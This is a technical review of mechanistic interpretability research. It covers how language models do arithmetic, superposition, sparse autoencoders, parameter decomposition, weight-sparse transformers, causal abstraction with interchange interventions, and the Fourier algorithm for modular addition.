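Arithmetic should be a good place to look for simple mechanisms, because a short algorithm for it exists and every model sees many examples. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such an algorithm in four language models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =" that the models answer in a single step, without written working.

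To find the components that matter, they replaced activations with those from a different sum and observed how the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers are needed for good performance. Most of these neurons follow a partial rule. For example, one is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a more likely answer.

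A few such rules can together determine an answer that none of them computes alone. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three.

Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most influential neurons for each operation as implementing rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and by less on other sums. In Pythia, they switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen according to the rules that apply to each sum, and accuracy fell close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The rules accumulated gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier algorithm.

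The evidence that partial rules matter is strong, but the 91% figure depends on a fairly loose classification. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule themselves, and they counted a neuron as matching a rule if the sums that most activated it had more than 60% overlap with the sums the rule covers. The rules also explain the model's mistakes poorly. Sums the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than sums it got right, and the only difference in the expected direction was that the rules supported the correct answer slightly less when the model was wrong. The models read numbers of up to three digits as single units, so models that read digit by digit might work differently.

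If this account is right, the models don't use one neat algorithm, but that is consistent with the argument from training. In the linear network, patterns grow separately and their effects add up, and nothing combines them into a procedure. This is a reason to expect the parts to be simple, but not to expect few of them. An explanation made of thousands of partial rules is much longer than the schoolbook method for subtraction, but it may be more accurate, because the models make mistakes and the schoolbook method would predict a correct answer every time.

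### One algorithm or many rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and reached a different conclusion. They found that these models represent a number n by its size and its position on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. The representation is a kind of helix that combines n with cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for each period T, nine quantities in all. To add two numbers, the model turns each dial by both amounts. For 27 + 35, the ten-unit dial turns to 7 and then 5 further, which leaves it at 2, the last digit of the answer, and the hundred-unit dial ends at 62.

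Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine quantities for the sum matched the model's activations better than a general statistical summary with 27. But they could not isolate the addition itself, the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the network uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also acknowledge that the dials may be one method among several. The helix for the sum had less effect on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, at 98% against about 80% for the others.

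The two accounts overlap. A neuron that reads the two-unit dial is active for even numbers or for odd ones, so it would also count as a partial rule. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use such periodic features, but think they are only part of the mechanism. The disagreement is about whether the model combines these pieces in an orderly way, and neither study settled that.

Later work makes a single answer for all models less likely. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a formula for accuracy that assumes a model uses the same procedure for numbers of every length. The formula fitted the additions of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, which may switch between algorithms. When the prompt forced Gemini Pro to work digit by digit, its errors fitted the formula too. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the models' answers, not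 their internal steps. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found partial rules in how models compare quantities, but noted that its methods could not rule out exact computation and that the same model might contain both.

A model can represent numbers well without having a general algorithm for adding them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that, in a small Llama model with extra training in arithmetic, the last digits of the two numbers were easy to recover from the activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Improving the representation did not stop the model's accuracy from collapsing as the numbers got longer. The model may lack a general procedure for addition, or it may be unable to represent longer numbers.

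## What the simple components are

The two accounts of addition conflict partly because they divide the network differently. Nikankin and colleagues looked for rules in single neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for dials, which are directions in activation space that span many neurons. Anyone building a theory on simple components has to say which division is right, or how to choose one.

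Many neurons, the most obvious candidates for simple components, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in a vision model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that biologists have found such neurons in brains too, and that larger units work no better as simple components. Attention heads also do several unrelated jobs, and some representations seem to extend over more than one layer.

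### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. The activations of a layer with d neurons are a point in d-dimensional space. If each feature is a direction in that space, and directions may overlap slightly, the layer can represent more than d features.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. To read off a colour, we multiply each of the two activations by that colour's matching coordinate and add the results. An absent colour should give 0, and any other value is interference from the colours that are present.

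| Colours present | Activations | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one colour is present, all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Two colours together are still recognisable at half strength, but three cancel out completely. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. It also makes neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron can respond to several features, as the first neuron here does to all three colours.

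Two dimensions leave little room, but large spaces have a great deal. At most d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions. To see how many can be nearly perpendicular, pick N directions at random by setting every coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two of them is an average of d random signs, and the chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so some choice of directions has no overlap above ε as long as

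N ≤ e^(dε²/4).

A space of 10,000 dimensions, one per neuron, has room for about 70 billion directions whose pairwise overlaps are at most 0.1. But interference from features active at the same time adds up. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so k active features disturb the reading of another by about √(k/d). With 10,000 dimensions, the disturbance is about 0.1 when 100 features are active and 0.5 when 2,500 are.

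### Computing in superposition

A network also has to compute with the features it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that must output, for every pair of on-off features, whether both are on. One neuron can do this for one pair, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) did in the "exclusive or" network. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

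Their construction needs far fewer. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it stays at 0 unless at least two of its features are on. To find out whether A and B are both on, we average the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each has a 5% chance of reading any given feature. About 25 neurons then read both A and B, and the average behaves as follows:

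- If only A and B are on, all 25 neurons output 1 and the average is 1.
- If only A is on, none of them is active and the average is 0.
- If A and some other feature C are on, only the neurons that also read C are active. That is about 5% of them, so the average is about 0.05 instead of 0.

10,000 neurons can replace 499,500, with small errors. No single neuron has its own meaning, because each takes input from about 50 features and contributes to more than a thousand pairs.

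Hänni and colleagues prove that when the inputs are themselves in superposition, a single layer needs only about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, to compute "A and B" for every pair of m features. Errors would build up over many layers, so they add layers that reduce them, and the required width then grows as m^(2/3). They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights computes all the pairs, since a suitable weighted sum of its neurons gives each answer. Researchers may therefore find a direction for "A and B" in a network that never uses it, so finding a feature is weak evidence that the network uses it. The theory covers only sparse on-off features, and its creators acknowledge that the whole approach could prove "thoroughly confused".

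Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that, for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although the number they can store grows exponentially with n. The proof is essentially a counting argument. If a network must rearrange m on-off features into a given order, there are m! possible orders. Each requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, this is 18.5 million bits, which at eight bits per weight takes 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix for about 1,500 neurons. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some mistakes, and they give a construction for pairs of features that comes close to the limit. At least for these tasks, the number of features a network computes cannot greatly exceed the number of its weights, so a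 formal theory could list them all without the list being astronomically long.

Researchers have also tested whether gradient descent finds such solutions. In the usual test, a network with 50 neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, about two of which are active at a time. Early results suggested that it did so in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the apparent success to a connection that carries inputs past the neurons and mixes them into one another's targets. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed that connection. When they trained the network on squared error, it computed 50 of the functions almost perfectly and the other 50 not at all. When they used the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more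 weight, it computed all 100 about equally well.

In the second network, each feature activates five to seven neurons and each neuron serves ten to twelve features. For every pair of features that used the same number of neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the other's neurons, and each time the output switched to the other feature. A network built from three numbers and a list of which neurons serve which feature has only 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. Computing half the functions and ignoring the rest gives 28 times the loss. This account of the trained network is unusually complete and closely resembles what Hänni and colleagues had proposed. But superposition here depended on the loss function as well as a shortage of neurons. Language models train on yet another loss, so the experiment does not settle how they compute.

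### Sparse autoencoders

If the components are directions in superposition, researchers need a way to find them. Standard statistical methods for finding the main directions in data cannot find more directions than there are dimensions. The most popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For an activation vector x it computes

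f = ReLU(Ax + b) and x̂ = Df + c,

and training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K).

Each column of D is a dictionary direction of length 1, and each fᵢ, called a latent, is the amount of the corresponding direction in x. The first term of the loss measures how badly x̂ matches x. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of latents, so that most are zero for any one input. If this works on the three colours, the autoencoder learns one latent per colour.

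The method has found many directions that make sense to people. Adler and Shavit cite work that found about twelve million in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that is active for text in several languages and for images. The researchers who found them thought the complete list was probably orders of magnitude longer.

The directions that minimise an autoencoder's loss can differ from those the network uses. Suppose two perpendicular features often occur together, each with strength 1. Representing them with separate latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for the combination, halfway between them, has strength √2 and incurs a penalty of only about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with room in its dictionary can therefore lower its loss by adding a latent for the pair, even if the network always treats the two features separately. The penalty also distorts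 the estimated strength of a single feature. If the true strength is 1 and the estimate is f, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.9.

In practice, the latents an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary and on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones. In the extreme case, every training example would get its own latent. Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem, since broad and narrow categories could both be real. Autoencoders trained on chat transcripts find good latents for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on general text usually don't. Sharkey and colleagues consider this dependence on the data undesirable in a method that people had hoped would find the fundamental units of computation.

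Autoencoders also leave a lot out. When researchers passed one layer of GPT-4 through an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Much of what was lost can be predicted from the original activations, so it is not just noise. Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the activations, which are the results of the computation, and would leave the weights that carry it out unexplained.

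### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for components in the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the originals. For each input, it estimates which components matter most, keeps a fixed number of them and trains those to reproduce the network's output. It also penalises complicated components. The method worked on small test networks, but every component was as large as the whole network, and the user had to guess how many should be active at once.

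Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, remove both difficulties. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, where part c responds to one direction, v_c, and writes to one direction, u_c. For each input x, a small extra network predicts how important each part is, as a number g_c(x) between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies part c by

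m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength. Apart from an auxiliary term, training minimises

‖W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ‖² + β₁·(change in output) + β₂·Σ |g_c(x)|^p.

The three terms keep the sum of the parts close to the original weights, keep the output unchanged no matter how strong the unimportant parts are, and minimize the number of important parts.

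The random strengths keep the method from discarding parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together could discard them. Removing either alone changes the output, so this method counts both as important.

The researchers tested the method on networks whose correct parts they already knew. One network stores five features in two dimensions, as directions that form a regular pentagon. Given 20 parts, the method used five, one for each feature, and left the rest almost at zero. It did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions. When the researchers inserted a layer that passes two dimensions on unchanged, the method found two parts for it and didn't split them further, whereas an autoencoder could keep adding latents.

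The parts still depend on the penalty β₂. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the original network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, which later turned out not to compute in superposition. With a suitable penalty, the method found one part per function in the first matrix and 50 parts that act as a single block in the second. When the penalty was too low, each function involved many parts of the first matrix, and when it was too high, the second matrix broke into about 100 parts. Attribution-based decomposition had also found about 100 parts there, which the researchers blame on a bad guess of how many should be active. Choosing a suitable penalty would be harder for a network whose correct decomposition is unknown.

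### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled this approach up to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They set the unimportant parts to random strengths, and also used an adversary that searches for the strengths that do the most damage. They added a penalty on parts that are important for many inputs. The method had room for 38,912 parts and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text.

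Many of these parts have a recognisable role. One is active for the word "it", and another for forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Most attention parts span several heads. Two parts together direct attention to recent words. Switching off one of them sharply reduced that attention, while switching off other parts of the same matrix had little effect. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of this mechanism.

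The strongest evidence that the parts belong to the network, and are not products of the method, is that the number used stays nearly constant when the number available changes. Given between half and four times the original capacity, the method used 6,500 to 7,000 parts, by a stricter count. Transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, used more latents roughly in proportion to the size of their dictionaries.

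However, the decomposition is far from exact. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. With the other parts at random strengths, it did about as well as the original had after 27%. The adversary did much more damage, and the gap between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320. The parts labelled unimportant can therefore change the output drastically in the right combination. The researchers reply that requiring full robustness might rule out good explanations, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of noise in unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They also lack a principled measure of how simple a part is, and they haven't explained how the parts interact at the nonlinear functions, which they would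 need to do to account for the model's behaviour.

### Training networks to have simple parts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) take the opposite approach and build networks that are easier to divide. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and the model can't easily spread a feature across many neurons.

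They then looked, for each of 20 simple tasks, for the smallest circuit that could do the task when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. One circuit, with just nine connections, determines whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

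Another circuit checks whether a list is inside another list. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the whole text, so two brackets in 20 words give the same average as one bracket in 10. This led to the prediction that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar mechanism.

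*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines components as small as single weights. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for training and use as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. Even in sparse models, some features remain spread over several neurons that also do other work, especially for harder tasks.

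Sparse models might still help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to end the string with a single mark. A similar edit to the record of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

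## Explanation as a causal match with a simpler algorithm

When the OpenAI researchers changed a model's record of an opening quotation mark, the closing mark changed too. Causal abstraction uses experiments of this kind to define explanation. It compares a network with a simpler algorithm that has named intermediate steps. The algorithm explains the network if changing one of these steps always has the same effect as changing the network's matching internal state.

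### Swapping internal states

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. A person might compute S = a + b first and then add c. To find out whether the network does the same, we pick a place L in the network, such as a group of neurons, that might hold S. Then we:

1. run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6;
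2. run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L, which should stand for S = 9;
3. run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at L with the recorded ones.

If L holds S, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. This swap, called an interchange intervention, is informative because 12 is not the correct answer for either input and L would produce a different output if it held something else. The last column of the table gives the share of all input pairs for which the output would still match the prediction.

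| What the rest of the network takes from L | Output after the swap | Agreement over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 100% |
| a only | 9 | 10% |
| a + b + c | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing | 6 | 6.7% |

For a network N, an algorithm A and two inputs x and x′, the condition is

N(x; L ← L(x′)) = A(x; S ← S(x′)),

where the arrow means that the value from x′ replaces the value from x. It must hold for every pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million pairs. The full definition covers every intermediate step, alone and in combination, and different steps must occupy different parts of the network.

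This test is stricter than training a small model, called a probe, to read a quantity from the activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses, but a swap changes the output only if later layers use the information in L. Geiger and colleagues also applied the test to two language models that judge the logical relation between two sentences. One got 88% of a hard test set right, and its internal states partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm for the task. The other got 46% right and showed no such match.

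Features often lie along directions that span several neurons, so swapping whole neurons may not be enough. Suppose two neurons hold S and c mixed together, as 0.6S + 0.8c and −0.8S + 0.6c, and the next layer recovers the sum correctly. Swapping the first neuron in the example above gives 14.4, and swapping the second gives 6.6. To get 12, we have to swap only the part of the activations that lies along the direction for S. For activations h and h′ and a direction r of length 1, the new activations are

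h + (r·h′ − r·h)r.

Here r is (0.6, −0.8). In a trained network nobody knows r beforehand, so researchers use gradient descent to find directions for which the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, applies this method to arithmetic in a Llama model.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. What counts as a good score depends on the task. An irrelevant location scores 6.7% in the addition example, but about 50% in a task where the answers are yes and no and both are equally common.

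The definition is exact, but for large networks researchers can only test it on a random sample of swaps. If 10,000 random swaps all succeed, we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all swaps would fail, but we can't conclude that none would.

### Several explanations can pass

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In the two-neuron "exclusive or" network, for example, neuron h₂ could be computing whether both inputs are 1 or how far their sum exceeds 1. When each input is 0 or 1, both accounts give h₂ the same values. Interchange interventions only insert values that some input produces, so they can't distinguish the two accounts.

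The other neuron, h₁, has the values 0, 1 and 2. An algorithm in which h₁ counts the inputs that are 1 passes every swap. If we treat outputs above 0.5 as 1 and all others as 0, the algorithm "at least one input is 1, but not both" also passes every swap, with h₁ recording only whether at least one input is 1. For example, inserting h₂ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives an output of −1, which counts as 0, as this algorithm predicts.

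Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how many explanations can fit the same network. They trained MLPs on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. For one "exclusive or" network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they tested two algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping their steps to neurons. They also started from the network and found 85 circuits that compute the function on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently labelled as logic gates in an average of 536 ways.

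The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

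These counts exaggerate the disagreement. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list which formulas for "exclusive or" pass, and only four of 56 do. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and match the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 reversed. The other two add a redundant check. Some of the gate labels also differ only in impossible cases. For example, a neuron computes "not both, or neither" in one labelling and copies "not both" in another. These would disagree only if both inputs were 1 and neither was.

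Other differences are real. A neuron with three activation levels can count as different gates depending on where we divide the levels, and the same step can match more than one neuron. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has one ideal explanation, given by its own internal computation. The experiments don't refute this, but they show that the usual tests can't identify that explanation.

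Studies of larger networks disagree about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and concluded that the circuits were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran a similar check on its own circuits and found that they were not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. The researchers also reached completely different conclusions about the same neurons depending on whether they disabled them by setting them to zero or by replacing them with values from other inputs.

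Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs could likewise accept any explanation that predicts them correctly. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to monitor or change one step of the computation, because they need to know where that step happens.

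### Any algorithm can match almost any network

The more freedom researchers have in translating activations into the algorithm's variables, the easier it is to find a match. The definition doesn't require the translation to use directions. It could be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom the definition is almost empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

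- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- in every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

In the addition example, suppose the network adds b and c first and never computes a + b. Each input still produces a different internal state, so a sufficiently complicated translation can compute a, b and c from the activations and set S = a + b. When we insert S = 9 and leave c = 3, the translation can turn this combination into the network's state on the input (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as predicted. The network passes the test even though only the translation adds a and b.

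Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such translations. They used a small MLP that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. When the translation could only rotate the activations, the expected algorithm fitted the early layers but not the last one, which seemed to show which layers carried out the algorithm. With a flexible nonlinear translation, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, and it scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

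The language models' task was to complete sentences such as one that says Juana and Kristi found a mango and ends "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With nonlinear translations, it perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights. It also matched trained models that were too small to do the task, though less well in some cases. So a perfect score doesn't show that the network can do what the algorithm does.

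In the comparison task, one algorithm, which only copies the first object before computing the answer, scored about 50% with every type of translation, even though the theorem implies that a perfect match exists. Sutter and colleagues think their translations were not powerful enough to find that match.

### Ruling out empty matches

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the language experiments, scores for linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and were nearly perfect only for the fully trained model. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a match relative to a chosen class of translations, which makes the restriction explicit. They know of no large pre-trained language model that represents a variable of such an algorithm nonlinearly. But they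 cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols and stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, a mechanism that a linear translation could miss.

Nobody has a principled argument for choosing linear translations. Sutter and colleagues find their results suggestive but say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. Their linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even these may have learned part of the task. Requiring linear translations doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either, because Méloux and colleagues still found many explanations when they matched variables directly to neurons, without any rotation.

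Some freedom in the translation is harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider concepts that each occupy their own group of coordinates. They prove that any reversible change of coordinates within a group preserves every causal match based on those groups, so two explanations that differ only in this way don't really disagree. Any other change breaks at least one match, unless it only rearranges coordinates and keeps track of where they went. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be on-off variables for two concepts, and replace them with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of inserting a fixed value. The theorem takes the groups as given, however, and choosing them is much of the problem.

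A second remedy is to require the match to hold for new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear translations scored low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Ordinary test sentences had not exposed this problem because they reused the training names. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that an unrestricted match shows, in a minimal sense, that the network implements the algorithm, because the match lets us control the outputs. But they argue that it explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a network has a variable for "these two objects are the same", it should set that variable correctly for symbols it hasn't compared before. They cite evidence that variables found with linear translations help predict how models perform on altered tasks, such as price comparisons in another currency.

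This requirement rules out translations that work like lookup tables, and it gives the explanation a practical use. But someone must choose which new inputs to test, and success on those inputs doesn't guarantee success on others.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* takes another approach and asks whether two networks use the same algorithm, without saying what it is. The method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Each trial makes this comparison once from each side. If s is the number of times the variant is at least as close, over n trials, the score is

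1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks are indistinguishable, the variant is closer in about half the comparisons, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If the variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

The researchers tested this on 600 small transformers they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They knew which of six algorithms each transformer used. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and averaged 0.01 between those four and the two that count. On the task with names, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

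If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But to make the variants, they must already know which components don't matter, and they still have to explain the small model.

### Partial matches and missing candidates

Most proposed algorithms match a trained network only some of the time. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4, the model represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it represented only their total. Between those layers, no partial sum matched the model all the time. The sum of the first two numbers matched best, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to the third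 while processing the second.

An algorithm that scores 70% may be mostly right or may be a misleading account of what the network does, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Uninformative explanations also tend to score higher. An algorithm that computes the whole total in one step scored 100% at every layer of GPT-2 small, because it doesn't specify how the model computes that total.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the share of swaps that succeed and the share of inputs for which the explanation proposes an intermediate step. They also allow different algorithms for different inputs. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one such combination covered 88% of the inputs with no failed swaps, while neither of its parts covered half. However, the combined explanation needs a list of which algorithm applies to which input, and neither measure takes this list into account.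 With enough algorithms and a long enough list, we could fit almost anything. A measure that counted the length of the explanation, such as the compression score of Gauderis and colleagues, would penalise long lists.

The definition also gives no method for coming up with the algorithm S. Gradient descent can only search the network for a place that matches an S somebody has already proposed. For "exclusive or", Méloux and colleagues could list every formula up to a certain size. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes proposing an algorithm as ad hoc for larger problems, and notes that it is difficult to write down a complete algorithm for predicting the next word of a text.

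## Explanation as a short proof

Interchange interventions test an explanation on a sample of inputs, and several explanations can pass the same test. A proof built on an explanation covers every input, and we can measure the proof's length. Researchers have tried such proofs on small networks whose whole algorithm they can write down. The best-studied of these networks adds two numbers modulo p.

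### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p, just as a clock shows 2 four hours after 10. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly got the training pairs right but failed on most of the others. It learned to add those too only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay researchers call grokking.

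The trained network places each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the point as two coordinates, cos(wn) and sin(wn). To add a and b, it then:

1. multiplies their coordinates to get the point for the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb);
2. gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc);
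3. adds up the scores for several frequencies and chooses the c with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when c equals a + b modulo p. The table shows the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1.

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
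| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer here, but the gap between the right answer's score and the next-highest score shrinks as p grows. For p = 113, any single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998, so a little noise could put a wrong answer ahead. Each frequency has different close wrong answers, so adding several frequencies separates the right answer from all of them. The transformer uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

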